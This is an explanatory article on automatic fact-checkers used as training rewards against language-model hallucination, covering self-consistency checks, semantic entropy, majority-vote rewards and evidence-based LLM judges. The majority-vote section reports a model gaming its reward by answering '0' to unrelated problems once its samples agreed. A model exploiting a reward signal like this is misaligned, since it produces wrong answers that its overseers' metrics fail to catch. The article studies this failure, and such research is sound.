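# Automatic fact-checkers as training signals against hallucination: self-consistency, language-model judges and their reliability where data is scarce

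## What a factuality oracle is and why training needs one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that reads well but is factually inaccurate or lacks support in external evidence. Developers can reduce hallucinations by training a model further with a reward that drops when the model makes a false statement. Such training needs something that decides which statements are false.

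A factuality oracle does that job automatically. It labels statements true or false, and the training procedure treats those labels as correct. The hallucination penalty is the part of the training objective that lowers the reward for statements the oracle rejects, and the policy is the model being trained. The word "oracle" describes a role and does not imply perfect accuracy, since every real oracle makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026) warn that "a verifier is not an oracle" in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, which researchers in the field call verifiers.

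### Ten claims, two of them false

Suppose a model writes a short biography of a chemist that makes ten claims. Eight are true, but the other two give her a prize she never won and the wrong year of death. Training should discourage the two false claims and leave the other eight alone. A single verdict on the whole biography can't do this, because it would either penalize the true claims along with the false ones or reward them all. Oracles for long answers therefore judge atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information.

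Real answers look much like this one. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), annotators checked machine-written biographies against Wikipedia and found support for 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's. Two in five of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so even a sentence is too coarse a unit to check. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from eleven models to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. The answers averaged 11.3 claims, and 21% of the claims that annotators could settle were false.

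Annotators could not settle another 29% of the claims, although they had web pages to consult for almost every one. An oracle with only two labels has to give such claims one label or the other. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual hallucination benchmark, chose two labels anyway, because a neutral label had caused most of the disagreement between its annotators.

### Why people cannot supply the labels

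The price of human checking depends on how hard the evidence is to find. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, or 10 to 15 cents a claim, for annotators who consulted English Wikipedia. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 a claim to have three professional annotators verify each one from scratch against web pages. Medical evidence takes even longer to read. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reports that expert annotators needed about six minutes per fact, and that two experts agreed on only 69% of their verdicts about whether a generated claim was accurate. Annotators for *MUCH* worked faster, at roughly 350 claims an hour, but labelling the whole dataset by hand would still have taken about 100 hours, so the project used GPT models instead, for roughly $50.

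Training needs far more verdicts than a benchmark does. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 8 billion parameters on 4,000 prompts and sampled four answers to each. At about 40 claims per answer, one pass over the prompts requires about 640,000 verdicts. These would take about 1,800 hours at the *MUCH* pace, or cost $4.8 million at the Japanese price. A handful of runs to tune the settings brings the total into the millions.

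Human fact-checking is too slow for training, as well as expensive. At $4 an answer, checking the 16,000 answers in that run would cost $64,000, which a large company could pay. But the policy writes new answers after every update, so they can't be checked in advance, and the next update has to wait for the verdicts. Chen and colleagues rebuilt an existing automatic checker to cut its time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, which is faster than any team of annotators works.

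### Why factual prose has no exact checker

In mathematics and programming, developers avoid human labels by using an ordinary program to check whether a maths answer matches the known result or a code patch passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls the result of such a check a verifiable reward. Short factual questions with a stored answer work in nearly the same way, since a program can compare the model's answer with the stored string.

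There is no answer key for a biography written by a model, because nobody knows in advance which claims the model will make or how it will phrase them, and the evidence is scattered over many documents. Correct answers can also change over time, as they can for 46% of the questions in the Japanese benchmark. Chen and colleagues conclude that no consistent and precise method exists for verifying long factual answers. That leaves checking by another language model, which is much slower than running a program. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Beyond Math and Code* that a small training run with 100 updates, three questions per update, 16 answers per question and five sentences per answer calls the checker 24,000 times.

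Maths checkers also make mistakes, so their contrast with factual checkers is one of degree. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Better parsing can fix such errors. Errors are harder to remove from a checker of factual prose, which also has to find evidence and interpret it.

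### The two main oracles

A self-consistency check accepts an answer when the model's repeated samples agree with it. If a model names the same birthplace in nearly all of 20 attempts, the check treats the birthplace as true, but it treats the claim as doubtful if the answers vary among several cities. The method needs no reference material, which makes it attractive where little exists. It cannot detect a self-consistent error, which is a wrong answer that the model repeats in all its samples.

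An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess another model's output. It may rely on retrieved evidence, such as a Wikipedia article, or only on what it learned in training. With good evidence, a judge can catch an error that the model being trained repeats every time. Without such evidence, as Fan and colleagues point out, the two models may share gaps in knowledge because developers train both on similar text.

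### The training loop

Whichever oracle a developer picks, training repeats four steps:

1. The policy samples several answers to the same prompt.
2. The oracle labels the claims in each answer.
3. The developer's code turns the labels into a numerical reward for each answer, or into pairs of a better and a worse answer.
4. An update to the policy's parameters makes the better-scoring answers more probable.

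In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this with each of the two oracles. They sampled ten biographies for each of 296 well-known people and scored each biography by the average score of its claims. They then paired biographies of the same person and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs, so a few hundred names yield thousands of training examples without human labels.

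They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model to keep the trained model from drifting too far from it. It needs no separate model to predict rewards. Later variants adapt DPO to factuality. For example, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses true-or-false labels to correct for pairs in which the preferred answer is the less factual one. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs collected before training starts.

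Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples new answers throughout training and rewards each one relative to the average of its group. If the policy writes four biographies of the chemist and the oracle accepts 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of their claims, the average is 85% and the biographies receive +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. The 80% biography becomes less likely here, but would become more likely in a group that averaged 60%. The original version also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, but Chen and colleagues do not. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the differences are all zero and the group provides no training signal.

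Tian and colleagues also had human raters count errors before and after training with the Wikipedia-based oracle, and the counts confirmed that the model became more accurate. On biographies, the raters put the share of correct claims at 58% before training and 85% after. The oracle's estimates were too high both times, at 67% and 92%, but showed about the same improvement. On medical questions, the oracle's estimates overstated the improvement, showing a gain of 27 percentage points where the raters found 18.

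### Counting an oracle's errors

An oracle can accept a false claim (a false positive) or reject a true one (a false negative). The false-positive rate, a, is the share of false claims that it accepts, and the false-negative rate, b, is the share of true claims that it rejects. Work on hallucination detectors often uses the opposite convention, in which a "positive" is a claim flagged as hallucinated.

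Take 100 biographies like the chemist's, with 1,000 claims in all, and an invented oracle that produces these counts:

| | Oracle accepts | Oracle rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True claims | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| False claims | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Here a, the share of false claims the oracle accepts, is 60/200, or 0.30, and b, the share of true claims it penalizes, is 80/800, or 0.10. The oracle judges 860 of the 1,000 claims correctly, compared with 800 for an oracle that accepts everything. Of the 220 claims it penalizes, 80 are true.

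Youden's J, defined as 1 − a − b, doesn't make a weak oracle look good, as plain accuracy can. A perfect oracle has a J of 1, the oracle in the table has a J of 0.60, and one that accepts everything has a J of 0. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) note in *Rate or Fate?* that an oracle with a negative J accepts false claims at a higher rate than true ones.

J also measures how much of the training signal remains after the oracle's errors. The oracle in the table accepts a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.3, so on average it accepts 7.8 claims from a biography with eight true claims and two false ones, and 9 from a biography with ten true claims. The true gap is 2 claims, but the policy is trained on a gap of 1.2, or 0.60 of the true gap. This arithmetic assumes that errors depend only on whether a claim is true. It fails when a certain phrasing or format leads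 the oracle to accept false claims, because the policy can learn to produce that phrasing or format.

Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on a standard set of 500 maths problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, giving a J of about 0.90. An LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, giving a J of about 0.50.

### Measuring stated confidence

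Some developers train a model to attach a probability to each claim so that readers can tell which claims are less reliable. The model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are true. Three measures are common in this work, and they can disagree.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, averaged over all claims. Lower is better. A claim stated at 80% scores 0.04 if true and 0.64 if false. If such claims are true 80% of the time, the average score is 0.16, and stating either 60% or 100% instead would raise it to 0.20. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the model states the true probability.

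Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts claims into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of claims. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with 0.5 meaning guesswork. For the chemist's biography, three ways of stating confidence score as follows:

| Confidence stated | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
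| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% for all ten claims | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 80% for all ten claims | 0.16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the eight true, 40% for the two false | 0.04 | 0.16 | 1.0 |

Assigning 80% to every claim is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the reader find the two errors. The scores in the last row separate true claims from false ones perfectly, but their ECE is worse than that of the uniform 80% because they are too low for the true claims and too high for the false ones.

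*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports the same measures for a model trained on questions that require combining several facts. With a reward for correctness alone, the model reached 63.0% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Since 37% of its answers were wrong, near-total confidence in every answer would produce those figures. Adding a Brier term to the reward left accuracy almost unchanged at 62.1%, lowered ECE to 0.03 and the Brier score to 0.21, and raised AUROC to 0.69. The labels came from comparing the model's answers with stored reference answers. If an oracle that errs supplied the labels instead, its errors would affect the confidence the model learns to state.

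### Low-resource domains

A low-resource domain is a language or a subject with little text, little reference material and few qualified annotators. In a low-resource language, an oracle may fail on everyday matters, such as the name of a government minister, because nobody has written about them online in that language. In a low-resource subject, such as a rare disease or a minor historical figure, these resources are scarce even in English.

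Policies do worse on obscure subjects. Min and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT's claims that were supported fell from 80% to 16% as the people it was asked about became more obscure. Oracles also have less material to work with in these areas. Tian and colleagues say that checking against reference texts is weak in niche domains, and Alansari and Luqman report that detectors which compare numerical representations of text can perform worse in low-resource languages.

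Even in a well-documented language, an evidence-based check depends on many institutions publishing trustworthy information online. For Japanese, Niwa and colleagues compiled a list of 1,397 trusted web domains that could count as evidence, drawing on government bodies, universities, members of a national newspaper association and companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Many languages have no comparable set of institutions publishing online. They also have fewer people who could provide gold labels, the verdicts by qualified humans that developers use to measure an oracle. This makes a and b hardest to estimate in the languages where the oracle is likely to be least reliable.

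## Checking a model's answers against its own repeated samples

A self-consistency check assumes that a model will give the same answer each time it is asked if it has learned the fact, and different answers if it is guessing. This holds often enough for the check to catch many errors. The check fails when the model has learned something false, and training on its verdicts can make a model repeat the same wrong answer where it previously gave several different ones.

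### From repeated samples to a score

The check has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question k times, with enough randomness that the answers can differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong in one cluster even though the wording differs. The usual test is mutual entailment, which puts two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question.
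3. Score the agreement. The simplest score is the share of answers in the largest cluster. Semantic entropy also depends on how the remaining answers spread out.

Semantic entropy, in its simplest form, is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in cluster i. Suppose ten answers to "Where was the chemist born?" form clusters of 6, 3 and 1. The three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Other splits give other values:

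| Cluster sizes | Largest share | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.23 |
| ten clusters of 1 | 10% | 2.30 |

The most common answer has the same share in both middle rows, but entropy is higher when the other four answers also differ from each other. Ten identical answers score 0 whether they are right or wrong, because the formula uses only how often each answer occurs.

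An oracle that gives yes-or-no verdicts also needs a cut-off. If it accepts only answers with an entropy below 0.5, for example, it rejects the 6-3-1 case. A stricter cut-off lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate, but even the strictest one accepts every self-consistent error.

### Early evidence that agreement tracks truth

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) applied the idea to long answers. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers then sampled 20 more passages on each subject and scored each original sentence by how well the new passages supported it. They tried five scoring methods, from counting rare words to asking a language model whether a passage supported the sentence.

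Asking a language model worked best. For finding false sentences, its area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all cut-offs, was 93.4. The best measure based on GPT-3's own word probabilities scored 87.5, and guessing would score 73.0 because most of the sentences were false. For finding true sentences, the method scored 67.1, against 27.0 for guessing.

Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This barely changed the score for false sentences (93.6) but raised the score for true sentences to 73.1. The correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. So repeated samples did almost as well as real evidence at finding errors, and somewhat worse at recognising true statements. One reason may be that a sample that leaves out a fact counts against the sentence that mentions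 it.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*, working with short answers, to separate uncertainty about facts from variation in wording. They drew ten answers per question from a model with 30 billion parameters. On trivia questions, the ten answers had an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when the model got the question wrong and 1.9 when it got it right.

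Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.79, against 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. An AUROC of 0.79 means that a random wrong answer scores as more trustworthy than a random right one about a fifth of the time. The researchers designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed. They say it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

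Long answers need an extra step, because a model asked to continue a biography may describe the person's family one time and career the next. This looks like disagreement even if every statement is true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies into claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. The researchers sampled three new answers to each question, computed the entropy over those answers plus the original claim, and averaged over the questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

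### Choosing the number of samples, the temperature and the test

More samples give a steadier score but take more computation. If a model gives some answer 60% of the time, the share observed in ten samples has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. With 20 samples it is 11 points, and with 64 it is 6. In practice, small numbers of samples work fairly well. In Manakul and colleagues' tests, the correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76 when they cut the samples from 20 to 4, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough. But during training, even 20 samples per claim require a lot of computation. A run with 640,000 claims to check, like the one in the previous section, would need 12.8 million extra answers.

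Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the model raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a one-word answer has three options with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%. The entropy drops from 0.90 to 0.59, although the model itself hasn't changed. An entropy cut-off chosen at one temperature therefore doesn't apply at another.

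Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a sampling temperature of 0.5, which balanced the accuracy of the answers against their variety. Manakul and colleagues used 1.0, as did Farquhar and colleagues, who didn't find the method very sensitive to the details of sampling.

The equivalence test can separate answers that mean the same thing or group answers that differ. In the example, splitting the cluster of six into two clusters of three raises entropy from 0.90 to 1.31, while merging the clusters of six and three lowers it to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which the test separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", so the method marked a correct launch date as a likely confabulation. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their small entailment model's decisions by hand and found 92.7% correct on one dataset and 95.5% on the other. Those questions were in English, and the test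 may be less accurate in other languages.

A more capable test of whether two answers match doesn't always produce better training data. Tian and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with a crude rule that treats two answers as equal if they contain the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the". When they scored each claim by the share of samples that gave the most common answer, training with the rule produced a model whose biographies had 84.0% correct claims, compared with 79.4% when GPT-3.5 did the matching. They suspect that the rule errs in a consistent direction while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions. Preference training depends only on which of two answers scores higher, so a consistent bias does less harm than noise.

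### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same error. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples at temperature 0.5. They counted an error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. This strict definition leaves out many errors that are nearly as consistent. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time would give it in all 15 samples less than half the time.

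One study tested nine sizes of model from two families, Llama (1 to 70 billion parameters) and Qwen (3 to 72 billion), on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. The false-positive rate of a self-consistency check can therefore rise as models improve. For example, if a small model gives 100 wrong answers and a larger one gives 50, with 20 self-consistent errors each, a check that accepts only unanimous answers would accept 20% of the small model's errors and 40% of the larger one's.

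Tan and colleagues then asked whether other methods could detect these errors. They built two test sets, one containing only inconsistent errors and the other only self-consistent ones, each with an equal number of correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the set of science questions:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
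| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Same, plus a second model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. The researchers selected errors on which all samples agree, so their entropy is close to 0, and correct answers can only have equal or higher entropy. The other rows are more informative, because the selection doesn't force those methods to fail. Even a classifier that reads the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, does clearly worse on self-consistent errors.

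A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The overlap is probably this low partly because the Llama model is larger, so two equally capable models might share more errors.

Tan and colleagues passed each answer through the second model, trained another classifier on its hidden states and combined the two scores. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, this raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85 when the second model was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and to 0.88 when it was a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger Llama model's classifier scored 0.87 on its own, so most of the gain came from using a stronger model. These classifiers also need answers already labelled right or wrong, so they lose one of the main advantages of checking by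 repeated samples.

All nine models date from 2024, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) studies open-weight models that reason before answering, and concludes that reasoning concentrates their errors and that self-consistency checks do not detect them. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures a slightly different kind of consistency, whether a model applies the same concept consistently across related prompts. In its medical case study, more consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark scores. Neither paper repeats Tan and colleagues' comparison on today's strongest models, so we can't assume that self-consistent errors have disappeared or stayed level.

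### Agreement as a preference label

Tian and colleagues turned agreement into training data for long answers. The previous section described how they trained on pairs of biographies that an oracle had scored against Wikipedia. They built a second set of pairs without any reference text:

1. GPT-3.5 split each biography into atomic claims and rewrote each claim as a question. The wording mattered. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could draw the answer "basketball", so they preferred "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
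2. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters answered each question 20 times.
3. The share of answers in the largest cluster became the claim's score.
4. They paired the biographies by average score, as before.

Oddly, the score in step 3 measures how consistently the model answers the question, not whether that answer matches the claim in the biography. If a biography gives someone's birthplace as Lyon and 18 of the 20 answers are Paris, the claim still scores 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues' version reduces this problem by including the original claim among the answers.

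Both sets of pairs made the models more accurate. The table gives the share of claims that were correct, as judged by the Wikipedia-based checker:

| Model and task | Before | Agreement pairs | Wikipedia pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-1, biographies | 56.8% | 78.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-1, medical questions | 63.0% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Llama-2, biographies | 70.1% | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama-2, medical questions | 63.5% | 70.4% | 78.3% |

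On biographies, the agreement pairs produced most of the improvement, though they required no evidence. Some of that improvement came from the model making fewer claims. Llama-1's false claims per biography fell from 12.2 to 2.9, but its true claims also fell, from 13.8 to 10.6, whereas the Wikipedia pairs raised true claims to 14.8. On medical questions, the agreement pairs barely helped Llama-1, and its false claims per answer rose slightly.

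Two features of the experiment complicate the comparison. The checker that produced these scores had also labelled the Wikipedia pairs, which gives the model trained on them an advantage, and human raters checked only that model. The 20 answers always came from Llama-1, even when Llama-2 was being trained, so only the Llama-1 rows test a model against its own samples.

The experiment covered only well-known people and conditions, all with Wikipedia pages. The results provide little evidence about obscure subjects, where a model recalls fewer facts and repeats more false claims.

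### Majority vote as a reward

For questions with a short answer, developers can skip the pairs and use the vote directly. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question and took the most common one as the label. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the label and 0 otherwise. They trained on 32 of the 64 answers with GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with its group's average. They trained on the test questions themselves, without human labels or an answer key.

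In mathematics, training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. Some of this gain may not reflect new skill, since Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the model had already seen many of the MATH-500 problems. But Llama-3.1-8B also improved on MATH-500, from 48.6% to 63.7%. The trained models could beat the majority vote of the model they started from, because the labels improved along with the model.

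The same experiments gave much smaller gains on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across the six main models, GPQA scores changed by −1.4 to +4.9 points, while MATH-500 scores rose by 7 to 40 points. GPQA is closer to a test of factual knowledge than MATH-500 is.

### How wrong labels can give mostly correct rewards

At the start of training in one of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. A reward is correct if it is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi explain that wrong answers rarely match a wrong majority, so most of them get 0 even when the label is wrong.

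This is easy to work out for a single question. If the label is right, every reward is right. If the label is wrong, the rewards are wrong for two groups of answers: those that match the label, which earn 1 and shouldn't, and the correct ones, which earn 0. All other answers are wrong and rightly earn 0. Here are two invented cases of 64 answers to a question with a wrong label:

| | Match the wrong label | Correct | Other wrong answers | Rewards that are correct | Youden's J |
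| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered answers | 5 | 3 | 56 | 88% | −0.08 |
| Concentrated answers | 50 | 2 | 12 | 19% | −0.81 |

If 37% of questions have the right label and the rest look like the first row, overall reward accuracy is 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.875, or 92%, the same as in the experiment. If the rest look like the second row, it is only 49%, even though 37% of the labels are still right.

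Despite the 92%, training on some questions pushes the model the wrong way. In the first row, the oracle rewards five wrong answers and penalizes all three correct ones, so J is negative. The whole run can still be useful because the labels are right and J is 1 on the other 37% of questions. Practice on those can improve the model's general method, which may then correct some of the wrong majority answers.

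How widely wrong answers scatter also depends on the kind of question. A competition problem has many possible wrong answers, but a yes-or-no question has only one, so a wrong label on a yes-or-no question makes every reward wrong. Multiple-choice questions lie in between, which may partly explain the small gains on GPQA. Many factual questions have one especially likely wrong answer, such as a country's largest city when the question asks for its capital. I expect a wrong majority-vote label to produce more wrong rewards on those questions than in competition mathematics.

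### Why majority-vote training collapses

Training makes scattered answers more concentrated. In the earlier example, ten answers fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1. If the six are wrong and the three are right, the average reward is still 0.6, so GRPO without rescaling gives each of the six wrong answers +0.4 and each of the three right ones −0.6. If every round of training doubled the odds of the majority answer, its share would rise from 60% to 75%, then 86%, then 92%.

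*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is true. The labels don't correct the model's errors because they come from the model being trained. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes this kind of loop, in which the model's latest votes supply the labels for its next update.

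*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with other rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs, such as its confidence in each word. All of them sharpened the model's initial preferences. Performance rose and then fell with every method, and the timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the majority-vote runs, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps, even as the training reward climbed.

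This is compatible with the 92% reward accuracy in the earlier experiment, which is from the start of training, when answers to hard questions were scattered. As the answers concentrate, more of the wrong ones match a wrong label and are rewarded, so reward accuracy falls toward the share of labels that are right. The training reward rises meanwhile because it only measures agreement. In the invented example, the average reward on the question rises from 8% to 78% as the model settles on its wrong answer.

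Besides entrenching existing errors, collapse can lead a model to give wrong answers to problems it can solve. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on science problems with majority-vote rewards. By step 846, the model was answering "0" to unrelated problems and earning full reward because all its samples agreed. For a question about a sugar solution, its written reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams before it gave 0 as the final answer, so it could still solve the problem, but the reward no longer depended on doing so.

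Average accuracy can also hide the damage done by majority-vote training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models lost the correct answer on 21.6% of problems after this training and newly solved only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. The models became more reliable on some problems they could already solve and stopped producing correct answers to others.

### When training on agreement still helps

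The effect of sharpening depends most on the starting model. If the model's most common answer is usually right, sharpening makes it more reliable, and one sample becomes nearly as accurate as a majority vote. On hard questions, though, the most common answer can be wrong more often than right. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) showing that the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

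Small datasets are safer than large ones. He and colleagues found that training on a small, specialized set avoided collapse, even when the model's initial majority answer was wrong on every question. This fits Zuo and colleagues' gains, which came from small sets of test questions. On a training corpus of normal size, training collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. He and colleagues suggest using the number of steps before collapse as a quick test of how suitable a model is for reinforcement learning.

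Researchers still have no rule for telling in advance which votes to trust. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no formal framework describes when majority-vote labels are reliable, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is unsettled when label-free training works. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority label discards the spread of the answers, so a narrow win and a unanimous vote produce the same label. Using the spread is a partial remedy because it can make narrow majorities count for less, but it still gives full weight to an error the model repeats consistently.

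Majority voting works better with a small amount of outside checking. Gupta and Joshi reward the majority answer only if a proof checker confirms it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when the reward used true answers. In another study, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to votes that pass a check by a software tool. This beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, even though only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed were correct. Discarding every vote that failed the check made results worse.

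These remedies come from mathematics. An outside check on a claim about a person's birthplace requires documents and a model that can read them.

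## Having a language model check claims against evidence

Most checkers that compare claims with documents work in five steps. They split the answer into atomic claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, search for evidence, judge each claim against that evidence and combine the verdicts into a score.

Three systems established the method. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) checks biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) searches the web instead, so it can cover many more subjects. VeriScore (2024) also searches the web, but extracts only verifiable claims and skips opinions and advice. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sped up VeriScore for the training run described earlier.

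### Splitting the answer into claims

Suppose a model writes two sentences about an invented chemist:

> Anna Keller was a Swiss chemist born in Basel. She won the Basel Chemistry Prize in 1938 and taught in Geneva until her death in 1961.

In fact she never won the prize, and she died in 1963. Everything else is true. A splitting model might produce seven claims, including one that she won the prize and another that she won it in 1938. Four of the seven would be true, or 57%. If the splitter merged the two prize claims, four of six would be true, or 67%, for the same text.

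FActScore's instructions to its splitting model encourage this kind of overlap. One worked example splits a sentence about how the astronaut Michael Collins joined NASA's third group of astronauts and later served as a back-up pilot for Gemini 7. Five of the eight resulting claims state the first fact in increasing detail, so four would be false if Collins had joined a different group. Splitting can also create errors. Two of the eight claims leave out the word "back-up", and one of those describes Collins as the pilot of Gemini 7 rather than a back-up pilot.

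The next step restores lost context, for example by replacing "she" in "She died in 1961" with "the Swiss chemist Anna Keller" so that the claim works as a search query. Missing context is common even in the benchmarks for testing checkers. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected examples from 14 of these benchmarks, asked a language model whether each statement was verifiable as written, and discarded about 42% as ambiguous or unverifiable. One discarded statement was "This is not considered overpopulation", with nothing to show what "this" referred to.

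Some claims are hard to judge even with the names filled in. If the Keller answer went on to describe the research that won her the prize, that description would presuppose an earlier claim that is false. Min and colleagues let their annotators label such claims irrelevant, along with claims unrelated to the question. Between 8% and 15% of the labels were of this kind, depending on the model.

### Finding evidence about the right person

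The checker then searches for each claim. Here is one way the Keller answer could turn out:

| Claim | True? | What the search finds | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keller was Swiss | Yes | An encyclopedia entry on the Swiss chemist | Accept |
| She was a chemist | Yes | The same entry | Accept |
| She was born in Basel | Yes | Nothing about her birthplace | Reject |
| She won the prize | No | A page on a physicist with the same name, who won it in 1952 | Accept |
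| She won it in 1938 | No | The same page | Reject |
| She taught in Geneva until her death | Yes | A history of the university | Accept |
| She died in 1961 | No | An obituary from 1963 | Reject |

The checker makes two mistakes. It accepts a false claim because it confuses Keller with someone else with the same name, and it rejects a true one because it treats "not found" as "false". So a is 1/3, b is 1/4 and Youden's J is about 0.42. The score of four out of seven is still correct because the two mistakes cancel.

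A judge's mistakes seem to come more often from the evidence it is given than from careless reading. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from their most accurate checker, which used ChatGPT as the judge. In 21 of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. In five more, other passages distracted the judge, which gave the right verdict when shown only the relevant one. It misjudged only one claim when given just the right passage. Current models can run several searches and read whole pages, which should help them find the missing evidence if it exists.

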